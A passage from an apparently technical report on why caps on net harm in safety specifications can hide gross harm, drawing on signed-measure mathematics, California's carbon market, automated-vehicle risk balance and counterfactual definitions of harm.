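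Errors of this sort affect gross figures much more than net ones. Suppose that nothing changes in any of 1,000 cells, but each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The net figure will typically be off by only about 32 units because the errors largely cancel, but the sum of positive parts will average about 400 because it leaves out the negative errors. Using smaller cells reveals more real increases but can also add false ones.

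Net and gross totals can move in opposite directions. In national forest figures, for example, annual net loss was higher in 2015–2025 than in 2000–2015, although gross loss was lower. UN DESA (2026), the United Nations' economic and social department, gives gross forest loss as 10.9 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025, and net loss as 4.12 million. According to Dwyer's *UN report* (2025), an article on the UN's latest forest assessment, gross loss between 2000 and 2015 was 13.6 million hectares a year. But forests were also expanding faster then, by 9.9 million hectares a year compared with 6.8 million later, so net loss was only about 3.7 million hectares a year.

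These totals count a hectare of new trees as equal to a hectare of old forest. UN DESA reports that about 16 million hectares of primary forest, which has high ecological value, disappeared over the decade. A specification that subtracts new forest from cleared forest assumes that the new forest can replace what was cleared.

### Cancellation inside every cell

A finer grid does not always solve the problem, because the changes may alternate on a still smaller scale. Suppose a street runs from x = 0 to x = 1 and the change in harm has density sin(2πnx), where n is a positive whole number. If the model divides the street into n equal cells, each cell contains one full oscillation. The increases and reductions within each cell cancel exactly, so the model shows no change in any cell.

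The actual increases do not shrink as n grows. The density is positive in the first half of each cell, where its integral is

∫ sin(2πnx) dx from 0 to 1/(2n) = 1/(πn).

There are n cells, so gross harm is n × 1/(πn) = 1/π, or about 0.32, for every n. The reductions also total 1/π, so total variation is 2/π, or about 0.64.

Cells half as wide would reveal all of the gross harm if their edges fell where the density changes sign. But if the grid were shifted by a quarter of an oscillation, the increases and reductions would again cancel in every cell, except in the short pieces at the two ends of the street. Any fixed grid also misses nearly all of the gross harm if the oscillations are fast enough. The net change over any stretch of the street is at most 1/(πn) in either direction, so with 100 cells and n = 10,000, the model would show a gross harm of at most about 0.003.

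Herdegen, Liang and Shelley (2022), in *Vague and weak convergence of signed measures*, give conditions under which the positive parts of a sequence of signed measures converge to the positive part of its limit. Such a sequence converges weakly if its total, weighted by any bounded, continuous function, converges. For the street, all these weighted totals approach zero as n grows, because the weights hardly vary within one short oscillation, so the sequence converges weakly to the zero measure. Herdegen and colleagues prove that the positive and negative parts do not converge to those of the limit if the total variation stays above the limit's. For the street, the total variation stays at 2/π, while the limit's is zero.

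A world model that predicts no change anywhere on the street would therefore closely match all of these weighted totals when n is large, and still miss all of the gross harm. This could not happen if harm were nonnegative, because the plain total, which weights every point by 1, would then approach zero only if the harm did.

A limit on how sharply the density varies also limits how much harm the cells can hide. Suppose the density changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a cell of width w contains both increases and reductions, the density is zero somewhere inside it, and elsewhere in the cell it differs from zero by at most L times the distance to that point. The cell's total variation is then at most Lw²/2. The hidden amount is the smaller of the increases and the reductions, so it is at most half of that, or Lw²/4. Over the street's 1/w cells, this adds up to at most Lw/4. When n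 is 10, L is about 63, so cells of width 0.001 can hide at most about 0.016 units of gross harm.

Such a limit may be reasonable for a pollutant that spreads through the air. It is much harder to justify for harm to individuals, because an action can injure one resident of a building and help the person next door.

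## Moving harm between regions and groups

A limit on a city's harm can apply to the level after an action or to the change from a baseline. The four districts start with a total of 40 units of harm, so capping the level at 42 allows the same outcomes as capping the net change at 2. The two rules are therefore easy to confuse, but the numbers 42 and 2 mean different things to the people in a district.

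### Caps on levels and caps on changes

The cap of 42 on the city's level of harm also limits each district to 42, however harm moves between districts. For a district that starts at 10, that limit may be too loose to protect anyone.

Harm can fall in one district while rising in another, so capping the city's net change at 2 units does not cap each district's change at 2. If harm falls by 10 units in B, it can rise by 12 in A. A resident of A who hears that the AI system may add "at most 2 units of harm" could easily mistake this for a promise about A.

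The bound for terms with a floor limits such trades to the harm that already exists elsewhere, so harm in A can rise by at most 2 + 30 = 32 units. In general, if T is the baseline total and bₖ is district k's baseline harm, a net cap of B lets harm in district k rise by at most B + T − bₖ, to a final level of B + T.

The formula gives the least protection to the districts that start with the least harm. Suppose that the same 40 units had an uneven distribution at the start:

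| District | Harm before | Largest possible rise | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| B | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| C | 5 | 37 | 42 |
| D | 2 | 40 | 42 |

Harm in D could grow to 21 times its original level, while harm in A could not double. These maximums assume that harm elsewhere can fall to zero, which is rarely realistic. If no policy could remove more than half of any district's harm, harm in D could rise by at most 2 + 19 = 21 units.

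The two rules stop being equivalent when the baseline changes. Suppose the baseline is a forecast of harm without the AI system, and the forecast for the city is 60 units because of a coming heatwave. A net cap of 2 then allows a total of 62, while a level cap of 42 still allows only 42. This can be a reason to prefer the net cap, because the system may be unable to keep harm at 42 during a heatwave. But the net cap is risky if the baseline resets after every action. Ten actions that each add 2 units would all comply, and together would raise the city's total from 40 to 60.

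If the sum also counts new benefits as negative harm, the amount of existing harm no longer limits how much new harm can be offset. Harm in A could rise by 1,000 units and still meet the net cap of 2 if the specification valued extra income or saved travel time elsewhere at 998 units.

### Trading under California's carbon cap

Pollution markets cap a total and let polluters decide where to make the reductions. California's greenhouse gas market, a well-studied example, opened in 2013. According to *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018), it covers power plants, refineries and other facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons a year. It also covers emissions from generating the electricity that California imports. A company must hand in one allowance for each ton. The number of allowances is the cap, which the state lowered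 by 3% to 3.5% a year between 2015 and 2020. If cutting emissions is expensive for a company, it can buy allowances from another that can cut them more cheaply.

The case for trading is that it costs less. Suppose two plants emit 100 tons each and the state wants a total of 140. One plant can cut emissions for $10 a ton and the other for $50. If each has to cut 30 tons, the cost is $300 + $1,500 = $1,800. If they can trade, the cheaper plant cuts all 60 tons for $600. The climate benefit is the same, but the people living near the other plant get no reduction. That plant could even raise its emissions to 120 tons if the cheaper one cut its own to 20.

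Emissions cannot be negative, so the state's cap on total emissions is also a cap on each plant's emissions. A plant's neighbours learn very little from this, because the state's cap is far larger than any one plant's emissions.

The market also has negative terms, because a company can cover part of its emissions with offsets, which are credits for reductions in places or industries outside the cap, such as forests in other states. In the market's early years, offsets could cover up to 8% of a company's emissions. Allowances had to cover only the other 92%, so total emissions could be as high as 1/0.92, or about 1.09, times the cap. Cushing and colleagues report that offsets covered a little over 4.4% in 2013 and 2014, and that about three quarters of the credits came from projects outside California. In *Environmental Justice Options in California's Cap-and-Trade Program*, a chapter for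 a state advisory committee, Roedner Sutter and Fowlie (2025) describe a remedy. The state could withdraw one allowance for every offset that companies use, which would bring the limit on total emissions back down to the cap.

Whether trading favours richer or poorer neighbourhoods depends on how much it costs each plant to cut pollution. An earlier version (2020) of *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2023) works through both cases. The gap in pollution between disadvantaged communities and others will widen if the plants upwind of those communities are the expensive ones to clean up, because they will cut less, and will narrow if they are the cheap ones. Researchers can rarely observe these costs, so theory alone cannot predict whether the gap will widen or narrow.

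### The capped gas and the local harm

Carbon dioxide contributes to climate change wherever a plant emits it, but it doesn't directly harm people at the concentrations normally found outdoors. The harm to neighbours comes from the fine particles, nitrogen oxides, sulfur oxides and toxic chemicals that leave the same chimneys. California's carbon market does not cap these co-pollutants. Even perfect compliance with the cap therefore sets no limit on the harm to a neighbourhood, because the capped total doesn't include that harm.

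The two quantities tend to move together. Cushing and colleagues estimate that when a facility's greenhouse gas emissions changed by 1%, its toxic chemical emissions changed by 0.91% in the same direction on average, and its fine particle emissions by 0.66%. They explain that the link is loose because a filter that removes particles uses energy, which can raise greenhouse gas emissions, while a plant that saves energy may still release the same toxic chemicals from other processes.

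Roedner Sutter and Fowlie report that between 2013 and 2020, greenhouse gas emissions fell while sulfur dioxide emissions rose at 30% of facilities. At another 17%, greenhouse gas emissions rose while local pollutant emissions fell. They call the carbon market a relatively blunt tool for improving local air quality.

A trade that is neutral for the climate can raise total local pollution. *Measuring and Evaluating Implicit Air Pollution Trades on the European Carbon Market* describes each sale of a carbon allowance as an implicit trade in co-pollutants that does not balance ton for ton. Suppose a plant that releases 1 kilogram of sulfur dioxide per ton of carbon dioxide sells 1,000 one-ton allowances to a plant that releases 5 kilograms per ton. Carbon dioxide emissions stay the same, but sulfur dioxide emissions rise by 4,000 kilograms.

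### Emissions near the regulated plants

Cushing and colleagues compared average annual emissions in 2011 and 2012, the two years before the market opened, with those in its first three years. They matched 322 regulated facilities to census neighbourhoods within 2.5 miles.

They found that 52% of the facilities had higher greenhouse gas emissions after trading began. The facilities' combined emissions rose by about 6.8 million tons a year. The state's total still stayed under the cap, and the state reported an overall reduction. Most of that reduction came from companies buying less power from coal plants in other states, which masked the increase within California.

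Among local pollutants, emissions of fine particles rose at 51% of facilities, toxic chemicals at 52%, nitrogen oxides at 46% and sulfur oxides at 44%. Emissions of both greenhouse gases and fine particles increased near 1,360 neighbourhoods with 2.3 million residents. California classed 54% of these neighbourhoods as disadvantaged, compared with 31% of those where greenhouse gas emissions from nearby facilities fell.

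Cushing and colleagues call these results preliminary. They cover only three years of trading and leave out pollution from transport. The state had also issued more allowances than companies needed, because the recession that began in 2008 had reduced emissions more than expected. The cap therefore barely constrained companies, so the results are little guide to what a tight cap would do. Local emissions fell more in 2015 than in earlier years, and Cushing and colleagues thought further reductions might follow as the cap came down.

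The comparison also cannot establish that trading caused the increases, an objection Hernandez-Cortes and Meng make in *The Importance of Causality and Pollution Dispersal in Quantifying Pollution Disparity Consequences* (2022). Emissions also depend on energy prices and the state of the economy, which changed during those years. Without unregulated plants for comparison, nobody can tell how much of a change is due to the market. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng also object that a 2.5-mile circle is a poor guide to who breathes the pollution, which can travel more than 20 miles and goes further in some directions than others. A small circle may contain only disadvantaged neighbourhoods and so exaggerate their share, while a large one may understate it.

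Their own study used 106 regulated facilities and more than 200 unregulated ones. They first estimated how emission trends at the regulated facilities changed after 2013, relative to the unregulated ones. They then fed the estimated changes into an atmospheric model, which traced over two million paths the pollution could take. Finally, they compared the resulting pollution in disadvantaged areas with that in the rest of the state.

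The results are in the opposite direction from those of Cushing and colleagues. Between 2012 and 2017, the market reduced emissions from the sample by 3% to 9% a year, depending on the pollutant. The gap between disadvantaged and other communities narrowed by 6% to 10% a year for fine particles, coarser particles and nitrogen oxides. But that narrowing is an average over many places. In the earlier version of the paper, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng found that gaps widened for a few disadvantaged areas in Los Angeles County, while the Central Valley improved the most.

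Ash and Pastor (2023) argue in *Not So Clear* that this method cannot answer the question that worries critics of trading. It estimates one percentage change for all regulated facilities, although a market is meant to let them respond differently. If one plant makes deep cuts and another makes none, the method assigns both the same moderate cut. It also tends to predict that the pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and others will narrow. If disadvantaged areas have 20 units of pollution and others have 10, a 10% cut everywhere leaves 18 and 9, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 9 regardless of what the individual plants did.

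Hernandez-Cortes and Meng reply that nobody can estimate a separate effect for each facility, because nobody can observe what a given facility would have emitted without the market. Researchers instead have to choose a characteristic that might explain why the effect differs between facilities. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng let the effect vary with the size of a facility's emissions and got similar results. Ash and Pastor answer that size is a poor guide to which facilities are close to disadvantaged communities.

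There is also a dispute about the data. The sample leaves out power plants, refineries and the largest remaining emitters, to avoid confusing the market's effect with that of other climate rules and to make the two groups more comparable. According to Ash and Pastor, it covers only about 5% of the greenhouse gases that the market regulates. They also found that the state's records gave a different regulatory status for some facilities. Roedner Sutter and Fowlie set the original estimates beside a later re-estimate that Pastor presented in 2024:

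| Pollutant | Annual reduction, original estimate | Annual reduction, Pastor's re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 9% | 3.2% |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 5% | 2.3% |
| Coarser particles (PM10) | 4% | 0.7% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3% | 0.0% |

Even the lower estimates do not show that trading increased average emissions of any of these pollutants. Other studies also found improvements in disadvantaged communities. *California's GHG cap and trade program and the equity of air toxic releases* (Sheriff, 2024) found that exposure to toxic chemicals from regulated facilities fell in minority communities relative to others. A report by OEHHA, the state's office for environmental health hazards, titled *Benefits and Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Limits on Disadvantaged Communities*, found that these communities gained the most from lower emissions, though a wide gap remained. Burtraw and Roy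 (2023), writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, found that emissions in disadvantaged communities fell at least as fast as the state average, with notable exceptions, often in densely populated areas.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the market did not leave disadvantaged communities as a whole worse off. The evidence on particular neighbourhoods is much weaker, but the widening gaps in Los Angeles suggest that some did lose out. The cap itself gave individual neighbourhoods no protection. The state has since extended the market under the name Cap-and-Invest, and CALÓ News reports that environmental justice groups still consider it inadequate.

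More recent work explains why a lower total can leave an unequal distribution in place. Koolik, Bullard and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating air pollution disparities requires more than emission reduction*, write the absolute gap in exposure as a product:

absolute gap = emissions × average exposure per unit of emissions × relative gap.

The absolute gap is the difference between a group's exposure and the population average, and the relative gap is that difference as a percentage of the average. If average exposure is 10 units and one group's is 12, the absolute gap is 2 units and the relative gap is 20%. If every source then halves its emissions, the exposures fall to 5 and 6. The absolute gap shrinks to 1 unit, but the relative gap is still 20%. Only a change in where the pollution occurs can reduce the relative gap. Koolik and colleagues suggest that avoiding statewide policies that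 ignore location, such as cap-and-trade, may help, though they did not evaluate California's market.

Pollution can also leave the area that a total covers. *Administrative Boundary Reforms and Firm Pollution in China* (2026) uses satellite data to show that, after reforms to local government boundaries, nitrogen dioxide fell in the reformed areas, while nitrogen dioxide and fine particles rose within 20 kilometres of them. Records of firms' emissions show the same pattern. Places downwind of the reformed areas had no extra increase, which suggests that the sources of pollution shifted to neighbouring counties, rather than that wind carried the pollution there. A specification that covered only the reformed areas would count the local fall as an improvement and miss the rise nearby.

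### The Kaldor–Hicks test

Economists have a standard argument for accepting a change that harms some people. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which dates from 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose the residents of district B would pay up to $900 for the cleaner air that an action brings them, and the residents of A would accept $800 for putting up with dirtier air. The action passes the test even if A's residents receive nothing. If every unit of harm has the same price, any action that lowers net harm passes. Compensation would make the change good for everyone, but a cap on net harm does not require it. In a carbon market, the buyer of allowances pays the firm that sells them, not the people who live near the buyer. California law directs a quarter of the revenue from the state's carbon market to climate projects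 that benefit disadvantaged communities. This is a form of compensation, but it does not depend on how much pollution any one neighbourhood has gained.

### Positive risk balance for automated vehicles

The same question about totals arises with automated vehicles, where compensation is a less convincing answer because the harm can be death. In 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry said the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers. This criterion is known as a *positive risk balance*. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the German car industry in particular has adopted it as its guide to acceptable safety.

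A positive risk balance caps the net change in harm at zero, with groups of road users as the parts and human driving as the baseline. Baseline harm again limits how much the harm to any one group can rise. If human drivers would kill 1,000 car occupants and 200 pedestrians, automated cars could kill up to 1,200 pedestrians and still meet the criterion if no occupants died.

Koopman and Widen consider the criterion insufficient, though they do not reject it. They quote a less extreme case from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Net deaths fall by 900, yet the public may not accept the result. In another of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They call such a shift *risk transfer* and think it is especially hard to justify when it puts a vulnerable group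 at greater risk, such as pedestrians, road workers or people with disabilities. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls.

Designers can also transfer risk deliberately by programming how a car responds when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule that once the car is likely to hurt someone, it may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that this rule may not minimise total harm, but defend it as workable until people agree on something better.

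The choice of baseline can hide a different kind of offset. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance. A manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents 20 of them, and a computer driver, which causes 10 more. The new cars have 90 crashes, 10% fewer than the ordinary cars, but would have only 80 if people kept the automatic braking and drove themselves. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis by Goodall of one driver-assistance feature, which estimated that crash rates were 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, even though the cars were much safer than the average American vehicle. Comparing the computer with a human driver in the same car would reveal the extra crashes.

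Road conditions matter too. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A company that operates on safe roads in good weather could therefore have fewer deaths per mile than the average human driver without driving any better.

The main argument for a positive risk balance is that delay leads to avoidable deaths. In a 2017 report that Koopman and Widen cite, Kalra and Groves argued for allowing automated cars once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect. If regulators also required proof that no group was worse off, a small increase in risk to a few people might lead them to block a technology that would save thousands.

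People also move between groups. Someone who drives to work and walks home from the station is both an occupant and a pedestrian. If their yearly risk of death falls from 8 to 4 in a million as an occupant and rises from 2 to 3 in a million as a pedestrian, their total risk falls from 10 to 7, so they gain from the transfer. Someone who never travels by car doesn't get the reduction in occupant risk, and many children and older people travel almost entirely on foot or by bus.

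Checking every group also increases the chance of a false alarm. If a regulator tests 20 independent groups, and each test has a 5% probability of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is about 64%. Stricter tests would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real increases, especially in small groups. This seems a good reason to choose a short list of groups in advance, but not to look only at the total.

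### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has the most data on these questions. A Fortune article of November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, gives the company's latest results. In more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This easily meets the positive risk balance criterion for injuries.

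The figure also limits how much risk could have moved between groups. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's cars had 18. Crash counts cannot be negative, so no type of crash can account for more than 18. Any type that made up more than 18 of the original 100 must have become rarer. A type that made up 5 could have increased, but only to 18. If the net improvement had been 10%, the same type could have gone from 5 to 90. A large net improvement is therefore better evidence than a small one against a large transfer of risk.

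Crash rates by type of road user are more direct evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's researchers, found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. These groups are among the most likely to bear a transferred risk. The data thus show no transfer from car occupants to other broad groups of road users.

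They cannot rule out a transfer to a smaller group. "Pedestrians" includes children, wheelchair users and road workers, and a rise in injuries to one of these groups could be hidden by an overall fall in pedestrian injuries. Deaths are also too rare for a detailed comparison. Koopman and Widen give the American average as about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths in 270 million miles. With so few deaths divided among several groups, only a very large increase would be detectable.

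A particular risk can arise despite a good overall record, as it did on California's freeways. On November 11, 2026, according to Fortune, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents would not add to its count of injury crashes. But a car that enters a construction closure particularly endangers road workers, one of the groups on Koopman and Widen's list. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. The state treated the freeway risk separately and did not let the company's good record elsewhere offset it.

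## Setting benefits against harms

Doctors usually let benefits offset harms. They prescribe a drug if they expect its benefits to outweigh its harms, even though some patients may get only the harms. Whether it makes sense to subtract a benefit from a harm depends on whether the benefit reduces the harm or only accompanies it. A drug can reduce a fever, but if a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and pays her $50,000, her leg is still broken, even though she may be better off on balance. A sum of signed terms doesn't distinguish these cases, because both the drug and the payment lower the total.

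### Harm overall and harm in one respect

The *counterfactual comparative account* is probably the most widely held definition of harm in philosophy. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives the standard version. An action harms someone overall exactly when she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her overall when she would have been worse off without it. Carlson contrasts this with *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in one respect. If a rescuer breaks your leg while saving your life, he probably benefits you overall but still does you pro tanto harm.

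"On balance" means that the account adds up the good and bad effects on a person before it classifies the action. Suppose a rescue saves your life, a benefit of 100 units to you, but breaks your leg, a harm of 5. With one entry per person, the rescue changes your harm by 5 − 100 = −95, and the positive part of that is zero. With separate entries for death and injury, gross harm is 5. The single entry merges cells again, this time within a person. A total of overall harms can therefore exclude benefits to other people and still offset harms and benefits within each person, so a specification meant to limit injuries has to count them separately.

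*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists among the most serious objections to the account that it makes it hard to see how we could harm people while benefiting them. The distinction also helps with this objection, because the rescuer harms the person in one respect but not overall.

Other objections concern the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone punches you and breaks your nose, but if he hadn't, someone else would have injured you more with a baseball bat. The account implies that the punch benefited you, which many people would find plainly false.

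Carlson argues that following the account can also lead to bad choices. In one example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting board 2 wins $100. You can hit either board at will, but not the ring. Suppose that if you had not hit board 1, you would have hit the ring, and that if you had not hit board 2, you would have missed everything. Then hitting board 1 harms you by $200, while hitting board 2 benefits you by $100. Yet you have no reason to aim at board 2. The problem arises because each throw has its own baseline. If the baseline for both is not throwing at all, hitting board 1 benefits you by $1,000 and hitting board 2 by $100, which ranks them sensibly.

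### Expected harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a number by fixing such a baseline, which they call the *default action*. For a new drug, it might be a placebo. They also assume a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is in each outcome. Let Uₐ be a patient's utility under action a, and U₀ the same patient's utility under the default. The expected harm and benefit of the action are

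E[h] = E[(U₀ − Uₐ)⁺] and E[b] = E[(Uₐ − U₀)⁺].

The formula takes the positive part for each patient before averaging, so one patient's gain cannot offset another's loss. Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities are related by

E[Uₐ] − E[U₀] = E[b] − E[h].

This is the Jordan decomposition again, applied to each patient's change in utility and then averaged over patients.

The theorem explains why a system that maximises expected utility is indifferent to some kinds of harm. Suppose one action has expected benefit b and expected harm h, and another has K more of each. Both actions have the same gain over the default, because (b + K) − (h + K) = b − h. The system therefore has no reason to choose the less harmful action, however large K is. The two actions also have the same net harm, so a cap on net harm allows both or neither.

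Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. In their model, three independent traits decide what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. For every 100 patients, this gives:

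| Patients who would | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| live only with treatment (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| live only without treatment (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Survivors with treatment | 80 | 80 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, both treatments raise expected utility by 0.3. Treatment 1 causes no harm, while treatment 2 combines a benefit of 0.4 with a harm of 0.1. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Treatment 2's 10% chance of harm is the kind of probability that the sample specification in ARIA's original programme thesis would limit.

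The 10% figure depends on the assumption that robust patients are as likely to be allergic as others, so the survival rates alone do not determine it. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, treatment 2 would harm nobody and 80% would still survive.

### A penalty for harm

To make a system averse to harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a *harm-penalized utility*, U − λh. A larger λ makes the system more averse to harm, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary utility. By the theorem, an action's expected gain over the default is E[b] − (1 + λ)E[h], so the system prefers the action to the default only if it brings more than 1 + λ units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and no treatment scores 0.5. If treatment 1 were unavailable, the system would choose treatment 2 over no treatment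 if λ were below 3.

With a penalty of λ = 100, an action that does 1,000 units of harm still beats the default if it brings more than 101,000 units of benefit, so the penalty does not limit harm. A specification meant to bound harm needs a separate requirement, such as E[h] ≤ B, that applies however large the benefit is.

Richens and colleagues prove that no objective is reliable if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. This includes the seemingly simpler approach of penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, without asking what would have happened otherwise. For any such objective, the effects of the actions could change so that a system using it chooses a needlessly harmful action, meaning that some alternative has lower expected harm and at least as much expected utility. This can happen even if the system retrains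 after the change. The proof requires only that the person's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes and not just on the action. It shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely one is.

Another example compares aversion to harm with aversion to risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100 without the assistant, she now loses $2,000.

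An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however large the penalty. With a small penalty, it prefers to scale up the investment. With a larger one, it scales the investment down or cancels it, because it tries to avoid ordinary market fluctuations that Alice would have faced anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, with the unchanged investment as the default, makes the $10 trade once λ is above about 12. Below that, it still multiplies the investment by 20, so a moderate aversion to harm gives Alice little protection.

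Richens and colleagues also apply the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a model fitted to data from randomised trials to predict how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default is a dose of zero. The dose with the largest expected improvement is 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A lower dose can halve the expected harm with 0.2% less improvement, or reduce it by 90% with 2% less.

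These results suggest that penalizing harm can sacrifice little benefit when several options are almost equally good. But they are calculations from a model, and nobody observed the same patients at both doses. Harm in this experiment means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so the calculation leaves out side effects, which may be the main reason to prefer a lower dose.

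### Default utilities and actual causes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that under this definition the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor's action did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval. To find out whether the drug itself is harmful, one should compare it with no treatment.

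Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a *default utility*, d, which depends on the context. The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* uses it to measure the amount of harm. If the actual outcome has utility u, and an alternative action leads to an outcome with utility u′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u).

An action's harm is the largest value that any alternative gives, or zero if the action did not cause the outcome. Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip on a $100 meal, and Alice has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, she harms him by $4, because $5 was the most she could have left. If she had $30 instead, leaving $20 would do no harm, even though $30 would have been better for him.

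The default utility also separates harm from a failure to benefit. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, this counts as harm under the counterfactual comparative account. Beckers and colleagues avoid that conclusion by setting the default to Robin having no clubs. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received clubs every season, they would set the default to Robin having them. Richens and colleagues handle similar cases by changing the default action. Both approaches require a judgement from outside the formula about what someone is owed.

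The two groups also use different notions of cause. Richens and colleagues use the "but-for" test in their basic definition: an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition of *actual causation*, which lets us hold some facts at their actual values during the test. In one of their examples, an autonomous car is about to hit a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, has no time to react. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the crash would have. By the but-for test, the car spared him a worse injury. But if we hold fixed that it never hit the other car, Bob would have been unhurt without the steering, so the steering caused his injury. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can still argue that the harm was justified because doing nothing would have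 been worse.

The harm figures for the two treatments depend on the default and the notion of cause. With treatment 2, the 20% of patients who are allergic die of the reaction. Half of them would have died of the disease anyway, so the but-for comparison with no treatment puts the harm at only 10%. Under actual causation, the reaction caused all of these deaths, because it killed the patients before the disease could. Beckers and colleagues therefore put the harm at 20%.

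Treatment 1 never kills anyone, but 20% of patients die because it doesn't work on them. Four fifths of these patients would have survived with treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues compare each action with every alternative and set the default utility at being cured, so they count 16% as harmed. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. For every 100 patients:

| Action | Deaths | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
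|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The same method gives the 46. Of the 50 patients who die without treatment, only the 4 who are both resistant and allergic would still have died whichever treatment they received.

Both measures rank treatment 1 above treatment 2, but they differ sharply on leaving people untreated. Under the rival definition, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm, which Beckers and colleagues consider a serious fault. The fault matters most for a rule that limits harm and ignores benefit, because treating nobody always satisfies such a rule. The harm-penalized utility is less affected because it also counts the lives that treatment saves.

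Richens and colleagues object that the other measure compares each patient's result with the best possible treatment for that patient, which the doctor may be unable to identify. Medical research normally compares a drug with a placebo or no treatment. The other measure also depends on which other treatments are available. If treatment 2 went off the market, the measured harm from treatment 1 would fall from 16% to zero, although its effects on patients would be the same. A fixed default action seems the better choice for limiting the harm that a system adds to the world, provided that people judge separately whether the system does enough good.

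Neither basic measure fully answers whether a later benefit removes an earlier harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Bob has $1, and Alice steals a further sum through his credit card. Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, so if that is the default utility, the theft counts as harmless under Beckers and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues present this as a problem, but their own basic definition also gives zero harm, because Eve would have given Bob nothing if Alice hadn't robbed him. To count the theft as harmful despite the repayment, they have to measure its direct effect on Bob separately from its effect through Eve.

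Beckers and colleagues also question whether benefit is just the opposite of harm. They propose separate thresholds for harm and benefit, with a neutral range between them. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a $10 gift does $5 of harm and a $25 gift brings $5 of benefit. Replacing the $10 gift with the $25 one adds $15 of value but removes only $5 of harm and adds $5 of benefit, because the other $5 falls in the neutral range. With such a range, the change in utility no longer equals benefit minus harm.

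### Summing expected harm across people

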